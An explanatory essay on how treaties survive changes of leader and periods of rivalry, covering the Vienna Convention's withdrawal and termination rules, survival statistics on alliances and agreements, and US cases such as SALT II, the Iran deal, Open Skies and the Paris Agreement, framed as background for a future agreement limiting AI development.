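# How treaties survive changes of leader and periods of rivalry, and what this means for an agreement on AI

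## What does it mean for a treaty to survive?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Treaties limit weapons, fix borders, regulate trade and set up international organisations, and their drafters usually expect them to outlast the governments that negotiated them. A treaty binds the state, not the person who signed it, so it remains in force after an election, a coup or a death in office. A new leader can still give notice and leave, suspend the treaty, or stop sending the inspectors and reports it requires. The governments that made the treaty may also do any of these things if they quarrel. Some treaties have lasted through decades of leadership changes and quarrels, while others have collapsed within a few years of signature.

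### Three tests of survival

A treaty is in force if it still legally binds its parties. It is working if the activities it calls for, such as inspections, meetings and exchanges of data, take place. It is observed if the parties keep within its limits.

A treaty can pass one of these tests and fail another. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was still in force in 2024, although inspectors had stopped visiting and the two governments had stopped exchanging data. In the 1980s the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force and international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but Iraq was violating the treaty by pursuing a secret weapons programme. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, never entered into force, yet the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits for years.

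A treaty can remain in force while it is moribund in practice. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer lists this among the informal ways in which states loosen their commitments, along with following an unratified treaty in practice and staying away from a treaty's activities. It is hard to tell how many treaties are moribund, but there is a count for international organisations. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52 percent were alive and functioning, nearly 38 percent were "zombies" that went on operating without progress towards their mandates, and around 10 percent were essentially dead. Checking only whether the organisations still existed would not have distinguished the zombies from the functioning ones. In a policy brief for the United Nations University,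 Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with their past level, a method that would suit a treaty commission equally well.

Staying in force is not always good, either. For *Evolution of Treaties*, a study of how states make arms control treaties, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts. He concluded that even a partly successful treaty is worth keeping, since it may be a step towards the next one. But he thought that after repeated violations, especially of a bilateral disarmament treaty, it could be better to end the treaty than to leave it as "a monument to what can be ignored".

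### The life of a treaty

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the general rules on making, keeping and ending treaties.

Bennett found that work on an arms control treaty often begins years or decades before formal talks, with officials drafting technical definitions and verification methods and waiting for a political opening to use them. Once negotiators have adopted a text, governments sign it. They can agree that signature alone will bind them, but major treaties normally also require ratification. Between signature and ratification, article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, which a new government can do by letter.

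Ratification is the domestic approval by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty it has signed. It takes effect between states when they exchange the documents recording it, or deposit them with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the word only for this international act. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents also make executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without that vote. Article 2 of the convention covers any written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so an executive agreement is a treaty under international law even though it is not one under US law. The convention does not cover political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not binding in international law.

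A treaty enters into force on the date, or after the number of ratifications, that it specifies. If it specifies neither, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. The Vienna Convention was concluded in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980, because it required 35 states to ratify or accede, followed by a thirty-day wait. States may apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, but any of them can stop by notifying the others that it will not become a party.

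The parties must then implement the treaty. Article 26 requires them to do so in good faith, and article 27 bars them from using their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. The treaty therefore still binds a state after its leader changes, because neither a new parliamentary majority nor a new statute excuses the state from its obligations to the other parties. Implementation also takes daily work that the law does not provide. Bennett stresses that the parties must keep talking, since without verified information they begin to second-guess each other's intentions.

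Amending a treaty requires a new agreement, and the parties must go through the steps of consent again unless the treaty provides otherwise. In a treaty with many parties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the old and new versions can be in force at the same time. Under article 70, the parties no longer have to carry out a treaty once it ends, but the rights and legal situations already created by carrying it out remain.

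### The default rules on ending a treaty

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, states may end, leave or suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the convention, and a change of government is not one of them.

Under the ordinary rule in Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that if a government ignores the treaty's conditions for leaving, its withdrawal is ineffective and it remains a party, so it may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

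Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. This wording came out of a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the convention. As Helfer recounts, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 to presume that a treaty with no exit clause lasts indefinitely, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock rejected such a general presumption and instead drew up lists of treaty types, with disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The drafters could not agree on the lists and settled for the vaguer test of intention and nature.

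North Korea ran into this rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee held that the omission was deliberate, since related treaties of the same period had exit clauses. It added that the rights belong to the people living in the country and that a change of government cannot take them away. The UN Secretary-General also refused the withdrawal, though he relied on article 54 and the lack of consent from the other parties. In a sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

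Article 60 covers material breach, meaning a repudiation the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If there are two parties, the injured party may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If there are more than two, the others may do the same by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own performance if a breach radically changes the position of all of them, as a secret arsenal might under a treaty limiting weapons. The injured state must notify the others and, except in special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. If it knew of the breach and kept acting as though the treaty were in force, it may have lost the right to end or suspend the treaty because of that breach.

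Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced, or use the article to leave a boundary treaty. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes this as a well-established rule that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances. A government that merely dislikes a treaty its predecessor agreed to would struggle to qualify. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a member of an agreement limiting AI development would have a stronger case if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced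 AI than the members have.

Under article 63 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, breaking off diplomatic relations does not affect the parties' obligations unless the treaty cannot operate without those relations. The convention does not settle what happens to a treaty when its parties go to war.

These rules bind states that have joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the rules apply to American treaties only where they are also customary international law. Article 62 is settled as custom, but Helfer calls the status of article 56 an open question, though at least one scholar insists that it has become custom.

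### Five ways in which agreements end or decay

- Expiry: a treaty with a fixed term lapses on a set date unless the parties extend it. Nobody has to denounce anything, and a government that wants the treaty gone need only do nothing.
- Withdrawal: a party leaves under the withdrawal clause, the article that lays down whether, how and on what grounds it may go, usually after a notice period. One party's departure ends a bilateral treaty. A multilateral treaty normally continues among the rest. Organisations show a similar resilience: von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, report that the organisation later died after one withdrawal in six, and they argue that a single departure is unlikely to be the cause.
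- Suspension: some or all of the duties stop while the treaty remains. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention forbids the parties in the meantime to obstruct a resumption. States also suspend treaties without any formal step, for instance during an armed conflict.
- Neglect: the parties let meetings lapse and reports go unwritten until the treaty is a dead letter. Lawyers call the end point desuetude. The convention contains no article on it, but Helfer counts it among the ways in which treaties do end in practice.
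- Replacement: all the parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject. Under article 59 the earlier one ends if they so intended or if the two cannot apply together. The old treaty is gone, but cooperation may be stronger than before.

The list does not include success, and treaties largely omit it too. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The clauses they do have mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the parties have reached the goal.

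### New governments and worsening relations

Any of these endings can result from a change of government or from growing distrust between governments. A new government may have different preferences even when relations with the treaty partner are good. A government that made the treaty and still sees the point of it may come to distrust the other side. The two pressures often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A new government has to be kept from leaving, or at least slowed down, while two hostile governments need a way to keep dealing with each other.

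A demanding ratification procedure tends to protect a treaty better against a change of leader than against rivalry. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, observe that supporters of ratification include people who want to constrain the government as well as people who like the policy. Those people may still be in the legislature when a new leader arrives, and can make leaving politically difficult. They can do very little about a foreign government that has closed its bases to inspectors. A standing body of officials from both sides tends to help more with rivalry, because it gives rivals a place to raise a suspicion before acting on it. But a new president who thinks the treaty is a mistake can decline to send a delegation.

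A fixed term can help a treaty survive a change of government but make it harder to keep during a period of rivalry. A sceptical new government may tolerate a treaty with three years left when it would have withdrawn from a permanent one. But two governments that are no longer speaking will find it hard to agree on an extension, and without one the treaty will lapse even if both would rather keep it. Bad relations alone need not end a treaty. Bennett found that trust makes arms control easier but is not essential, because states enter these treaties to serve their own interests.

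### Why survival does not prove that the design worked

If treaties with strict withdrawal clauses and busy commissions turn out to last longer, the clauses may have kept the parties from leaving. It is also possible that the governments willing to sign strict clauses already meant to comply and would have done so without them. This selection problem affects nearly all the evidence on what makes treaties last.

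*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the classic argument that a treaty can't be judged by compliance alone. It was a response to the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment plays little part in it. They concluded that talking, technical help and openness sustain compliance. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. To judge a treaty, one likewise has to know its "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

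A model of two states cutting tariffs shows why depth matters. Let C be what a state gains in a period when both comply, D what it gains by cheating while the other complies, and N what it gets with no treaty. If one side cheats, the other drops the treaty for T periods. With δ as the discount factor, the present value of one unit of benefit a period from now, the treaty holds only if

D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)(C − N).

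The left side is the gain from cheating once and the right side is the loss from the punishment. As the agreed cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the loss from punishment, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. In the worked example, tariffs start at 100 percent and δ is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The figures are illustrative, but the same caution applies to arms control, where a good record on shallow limits is weak evidence that deep ones would hold.

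One well-known attempt to measure how much of the apparent effect of treaties is due to selection comes from monetary policy. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments on their current account, which are mainly payments for trade. Simmons (2000) estimated that this promise made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether countries complied because of the promise or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. When she corrected for selection, the figure fell to 13 points.

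Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen out governments that do not intend to comply and keep the rest complying when they are later tempted to break it, because doing so would damage their reputation. They also found that most of the fall from 27 to 13 came from other choices in von Stein's model, chiefly how it handled the passage of time. With those choices held constant, allowing for selection lowered the estimated effect from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. When they instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to the original one. Simmons was defending her own result, and this single case cannot settle the argument over method, but both sides' figures still show some effect after allowing for selection.

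The IMF studies could compare many countries over many years under one rule, but the major arms control treaties are too few and too different from each other for that. Some of them, however, have faced a successor nobody expected or a crisis years after signing. Negotiators choose a treaty to suit the governments in power at the time and cannot tailor it to such events, so how it fares during them is better evidence about its design than its total lifespan. This evidence is still imperfect, and it can understate a design's value as well as overstate it. If negotiators insist on stronger clauses when they expect trouble, those clauses will appear most often in the treaties most likely to fail and will look less useful than they are.

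## Do agreements fail when leaders change?

States regularly leave treaties, but only a small share of them. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left one about every ten days on average. But of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, states had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent. Helfer inferred that a few treaties had turned out badly for many of their parties, which then left in groups.

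Many of these withdrawals had little to do with a quarrel or a new leader. Foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from outdated treaties, and a state that ratifies a revised labour or shipping convention may have to leave the older version at the same time. The records rarely include a motive, so Helfer could not say how many withdrawals followed a change of government. He also left out bilateral treaties, which account for far more withdrawals and include many of the nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow.

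By the end of 2004, states had left older treaties more often than recent ones. At least one state had withdrawn from 37 (14 percent) of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, and the share was lower for treaties from later periods. Helfer suggested that treaties may have an average shelf life, after which parties start to leave. But some of this pattern would appear even if states were no more likely to leave a treaty as it got older, because they had more time to leave the older ones. They had more than half a century to leave a treaty from 1947, but at most two years to leave one from 2003.

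### The annual risk of ending

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. For each year of an agreement's life, the researcher asks what share of the agreements still running at the start of the year ended during it. This share is the annual risk of ending, or hazard. If h₁ is the risk in the first year, h₂ the risk in the second and so on, the share of agreements still alive after n years is

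S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If agreements have a 5 percent risk of ending each year, about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) last 20 years, and half have ended by the end of the fourteenth year. At 2.5 percent a year, about 60 percent last 20 years. The risk can vary from year to year. A single year with a 30 percent risk ends about as many agreements as seven years at 5 percent, so an agreement that looks safe under one government may be unlikely to outlast it.

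Some agreements are still in force when the data stop, so their full lifespan is unknown. Researchers call these agreements censored and count each one only for the years they observed it. Leaving them out would make agreements look too short-lived, and treating them as permanent would understate the risk of ending. Suppose that out of 100 agreements, 5 end in their first year and another 10 are so recent that the data stop after one year. That leaves 85 to follow in the second year. If 4 of those end, the risk of ending in the second year is 4/85, or 4.7 percent, and the estimated share surviving both years is 0.95 × 0.953, or about 90.5 percent.

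To find out what raises or lowers the risk, researchers often use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary risk at age t, and x is 1 if some condition holds, such as a change of regime, and 0 otherwise. If exp(β) is 1.53, the condition raises the risk by 53 percent at every age. The researcher does not have to assume anything about how the ordinary risk changes with age.

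### Evidence from military alliances

The best statistical evidence on changes of leader comes from military alliances, because there are hundreds of them, they have written terms, and researchers have recorded how each one ended. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989. A member broke the agreement in 34 percent of cases, and in 25 percent the members replaced it with a new agreement on different terms. Another 16 percent ended because they had served their purpose, and 11 percent because an outside power conquered a member. The rest had not ended in any of these ways when the data stopped in 2001. The study counted an alliance as ending early only if it was broken or replaced, and treated the other cases as censored.

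For each year of an alliance, the study compared conditions in the two countries with those at signing. If either country's political institutions had changed by at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or autocracy, the risk of an early ending was 53 percent higher. In the example with a 5 percent annual risk, a lasting change of this kind after ten years would reduce the share of alliances still in force at twenty years from 36 to about 27 percent. The risk was 88 percent higher if either member's share of world military power had shifted by more than a tenth, and 62 percent higher if the outside threat to either had fallen sharply, though this last result depended on how large a fall counted as sharp.

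Most new leaders take office without a coup, a revolution or a transition to democracy, the usual forms of institutional change. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, therefore studied changes of leader themselves, using bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They asked whether the new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one. A prime minister who takes over from a party colleague would normally keep the same supporters, while an opposition leader who wins an election would often bring in different ones. Leeds and Mattes, in *Change in Source of Leader Support*, later extended the data on these changes in support to 2018, covering all countries with more than 500,000 people.

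Nondemocratic states were more likely to break alliances before their scheduled end when the leader's supporting coalition changed. In democracies, such a change had no effect on the probability of an early ending. This goes against the worry, which Alexis de Tocqueville expressed in the nineteenth century, that democracies change leaders and policies too often to be good at foreign policy.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, attribute the difference to how democracies choose leaders and make policy, which gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course. They found the same pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where new leaders with different supporters brought changes in democracies and nondemocracies alike. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) did find a difference between regimes in trade,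 but they counted formal disputes at the World Trade Organization. A change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute in autocracies and did not increase it in democracies. The two results are compatible, because a new government can change its trade policy without provoking a legal complaint.

Democracies may also look reliable partly because they promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking an alliance, and so choose obligations they can probably keep, such as a duty to consult rather than to fight. This is the selection problem again, and it affects Leeds and Savun's finding that the risk of violation was 55 percent lower when the members were democracies. Leeds and Savun also counted a state as democratic only if it was a democracy both at signing and in the year being studied, so a democracy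 that collapsed and then broke its alliance would not have counted against the democratic record.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to arms control. Allies share an enemy, and that enemy usually remains when a new leader takes office. Parties to an arms control treaty are often each other's enemies, and a politician can win votes by calling the treaty a concession to the other side. The findings are also averages over a century and many countries. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds said that Brexit and some of President Trump's changes to American foreign policy might be exceptions, and left open whether political polarisation would change the pattern.

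### Does the legal form of an agreement protect it?

If democratic procedures keep a new leader from changing course, an agreement that had to pass through more of them should be more likely to survive. The United States is a good place to test this because a president can choose between a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and two kinds of executive agreement. A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, which may approve the finished text or authorise a whole class of agreements in advance. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no approval from Congress.

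Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and executive agreements last. He tracked agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of international agreements that bind the United States, and counted an agreement as ended if it appeared in one edition but not the next. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. Nyarko concluded that a president can use the treaty procedure to offer other governments a more durable commitment. Some governments seem to agree, since American allies have at times asked for long-standing executive agreements to be turned into treaties.

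Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements Nyarko studied were sales of surplus American crops to developing countries. The United States made four of these with Taiwan by 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Each agreement was short, but the cooperation continued. If two countries made four three-year agreements in a row, Nyarko's method would record four endings in twelve years, an average risk of ending of one in three per year, even though the countries had never stopped working together.

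Koremenos thinks a short term may even make a deeper commitment possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The members renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos contrasts this with the permanent convention against racial discrimination. The United States ratified that convention as a treaty, but she argues that it required the country to change its behaviour much less.

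She supported the objection with a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with matters where conditions could change unpredictably, such as commodity prices. Presidents may therefore be choosing executive agreements for problems that call for short agreements. If so, the procedure would not explain how long the agreements last. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with specific terms were much more likely to end in renegotiation, which also fits her argument.

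The objection weakens Nyarko's evidence but does not show that he was wrong. He did not separate agreements that expired on schedule from those that a government abandoned, and only the abandoned ones help show whether Senate approval restrains a new president. START I, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, dropped off the State Department's list after it expired in December 2009, and under his method it counts the same as a treaty that a president abandoned.

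Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, pointed out that Nyarko's article is about how the United States enters agreements, while the pressing question by 2019 was how it leaves them. Cohen also noted that the data did not distinguish congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, although Nyarko thought that agreements that Congress approved after negotiation might last about as long as treaties. Agreements authorised in advance tended to end sooner. This would make sense if presidents use standing authority to make short agreements and renew them without going back to Congress.

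Leeds and Savun's study is a more direct test because it counts broken alliances separately from renegotiated ones. About three-quarters of the alliances in the study had been formally ratified, and the rest were less formal agreements, such as exchanges of diplomatic notes. States were less likely to renegotiate the ratified alliances, which suggests that ratification made them harder to change, but states were no less likely to break them. However, the sample includes many dictatorships, where ratification may be a formality, so the study doesn't establish how much a US Senate vote helps an agreement last.

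The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that a president would find it harder to withdraw alone from a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves by statute, than from a treaty, which the Senate approves. Others replied that the form makes little difference in practice, since around 70 percent of agreements have a withdrawal clause that a president can lawfully use in either case. In his first term, Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. He threatened to leave the World Trade Organization and the North American Free Trade Agreement, both of which Congress had approved by statute, but did not. The difference may have more to do with companies that had a stake in trade rules than with legal form.

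### Agreements that governments sign but do not ratify

A change of leader can also stop an agreement before it takes effect. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined the "ratification gap", the states that have signed an agreement but not ratified it. In an Uppsala University database of 128 arms control agreements, they found the gap concentrated in a handful. The share of signatories that had not ratified was 28 percent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. The Arms Trade Treaty also had the most missing ratifications, at 33. The group notes that United Nations records now show fewer missing ratifications for two of these treaties, with 25 for the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 signatories, or 22 percent, for the nuclear weapons ban.

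They then tested whether badly designed agreements had larger gaps. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

The group inferred from earlier research and individual cases, such as the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, that domestic politics was probably the main cause, but they did not test this. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Because a few agreements accounted for most of the gap, the analysis would have had difficulty detecting a moderate effect of design. Counting verification mechanisms is also a crude way to measure how demanding they are.

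Their point about delay is more persuasive. The longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely it is that a new government will have to decide on it. If there is a one-in-five chance of a change of government each year, the chance of at least one change in three years is about even. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 under Barack Obama. The Senate had still not approved it in April 2019, when Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature.

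### Four agreements under new presidents

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on those carrying several warheads. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the vote never took place. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as fatally flawed, but as president he announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the country over a limit. He kept to the treaty past the end of 1985, when it would have expired if it had entered into force. In May 1986, citing Soviet violations, he said its limits would no longer guide American decisions.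 That November, the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

Reagan had practical reasons to wait. SALT II allowed no more than ten warheads on a land-based missile, and the largest Soviet missiles could have carried more. Supporters of restraint argued that without the limits, the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could. Keeping within the limits also required little sacrifice at first, because the submarines he gave up were old and the bomber programme had not yet reached its ceiling. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250. The two governments were observing a weaker version of the agreement that suited them both, and Reagan dropped it once it got in the way of his plans.

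Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe as a deliberate way to avoid Senate ratification. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could undo an agreement made without Congress. Congress then passed a law giving itself time to review the agreement, but opponents lacked the Senate votes to block the deal.

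Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Congress had left its sanctions laws in place, so the president had to waive them every few months to keep the American side of the bargain. Trump stopped issuing the waivers, which required neither a withdrawal clause nor a notice period. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step.

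The Treaty on Open Skies had much stronger legal protection. It allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph military sites. The Senate approved it in 1993, and it entered into force in 2002. By late 2019 the Trump administration was considering leaving. In the annual defence bill that December, Congress required the administration to tell it at least 120 days before notifying the other members of withdrawal. The administration notified them in May 2020 without waiting 120 days, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the rule unconstitutionally interfered with the president's control of diplomacy. The United States left in November, when the treaty's six-month notice period ended. Joe Biden took office two months later and decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations. Russia left at the end of 2021, and the treaty remained in force among the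 other members.

American membership of the Paris Agreement on climate change has changed with every change of president since 2017. Obama joined in 2016 by executive agreement, without asking the Senate. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but a country could give notice only after the agreement had applied to it for three years, and withdrawal then took another year. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was a member again 30 days later. When Trump returned in January 2025, the three-year wait had already passed, so only the one-year notice period applied, and the United States left again in January 2026.

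What the new president expected to lose by leaving an agreement explains these outcomes better than its legal form does. Reagan thought the Soviet Union might build weapons faster without SALT II. Trump expected to get a better deal from Iran by restoring sanctions, and saw little value in Open Skies flights over Russia when the United States had its own satellites. Legal form does not explain the outcomes well. Reagan observed SALT II for more than five years, although its only binding force was a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Open Skies had the Senate's consent and a statute passed to slow withdrawal, but it took Trump six months to leave. The Senate had also approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it because he objected to it.

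How the United States had joined an agreement mattered more for rejoining it than for leaving it. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement with a letter because Obama had joined without a Senate vote. Returning to the Open Skies Treaty would probably have required a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Biden was unlikely to get. A demanding ratification procedure may therefore do little to stop a hostile president from leaving an agreement, while making it harder for a friendly successor to rejoin.

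These cases are compatible with the finding that democracies usually keep their alliances through changes of leader. They are well known partly because three of them ended in reversals, while agreements that new presidents kept get less attention. But they do show that a government negotiating with one particular country can't rely much on the average, especially if that country's main parties disagree about the agreement.

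### What a legislature can do to hold a president to a treaty

The US Constitution sets out how the president makes treaties but not who may end them. In 1978 President Carter gave notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether the president needed Congress's consent. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law goes further than the Open Skies rule, which required only advance notice, but a president could raise a similar constitutional objection to it.

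Congress has firmer control over money and domestic law. It can refuse to pay for weapons that would exceed a treaty's limits, even if the president no longer wants to observe those limits. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to do this for some of the SALT II limits, but the final bill contained only a non-binding appeal to the president. Congress can also write a treaty's requirements into American law. For example, a 1998 statute makes it a crime to possess chemical weapons, and it would remain in force even if a president left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, sanctions would return unless the president kept waiving them, so a president who opposed the deal could end the sanctions relief by doing nothing.

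None of these powers can make a president cooperate with another government. Congress can pay for inspections, but it can't compel the president to invite foreign inspectors or share secret data. A treaty that a legislature keeps in force against the president's wishes may therefore stop working. Legislatures are better at preserving domestic limits and making withdrawal slow and public than at maintaining the daily contact that many arms control treaties need.

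Some countries give their legislatures a stronger role in leaving treaties. In 2017 the British Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice of leaving the European Union, because leaving would change rights in domestic law. Parliament passed the act within weeks. South Africa's government gave notice in 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled the following February that the notice was invalid because Parliament had not approved it. The government revoked the notice in March, before the one-year notice period ended, so South Africa remained a member.

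## How should a treaty handle expiry and withdrawal?

If the International Criminal Court's treaty did not require a year's notice, South Africa would have left the court before its own judges could rule on the withdrawal. Besides the notice period, negotiators have to decide how long a treaty lasts, when a party may first leave, what reasons it must give, and which duties continue after it leaves.

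### The trade-off between easy and hard exit

An easy exit makes governments readier to join a treaty and to accept deep limits, because they can leave if the limits become dangerous. A hard exit makes each government's promise worth more to the others. Suppose there is a probability p that the treaty will turn against a state's interests, that this would cost it h a year, and that it would take w years to get out. The expected cost of being stuck is then

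p × h × w.

If a treaty has a 10 percent chance of harming a state by 100 units a year, the expected harm is 5 units when the state can leave in six months and 100 when it must stay another ten years. A government that values the treaty at 50 units would join if it could leave in six months, but not if it had to stay ten years. But a quick exit also makes the treaty less valuable, since the partners can leave just as quickly.

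The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, yet either side could leave on six months' notice. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, recount that Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on an exit clause. Nunn feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day force the United States to rely on the missiles it was giving up. Rodgers and Williams consider the clause essential to reaching agreement on the treaty.

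A long notice period can ease the trade-off. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that the right to leave insures a state against changed conditions, while the wait protects the others from sudden opportunism. In an arms treaty, a state could prepare in secret, announce its departure and start building before the others are ready. If the others need m months to make the same preparations and the notice period lasts n months, the leaver's head start is m − n months, or zero if n is at least as long as m. This assumes that every state obeys the treaty until the notice period ends, so a notice period doesn't protect against a state that cheats instead of leaving.

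### What negotiators choose

*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that, in a random sample of 234 agreements, 70 percent had withdrawal provisions and 19 percent had escape clauses. An escape clause lets a state stop meeting some duties for a while without leaving, as when a trade agreement allows temporary tariffs to protect a struggling industry. It suits a government that expects short emergencies. Such clauses usually place some burden on the state that uses them, such as having to compensate the other parties, because otherwise governments would use them whenever it was convenient.

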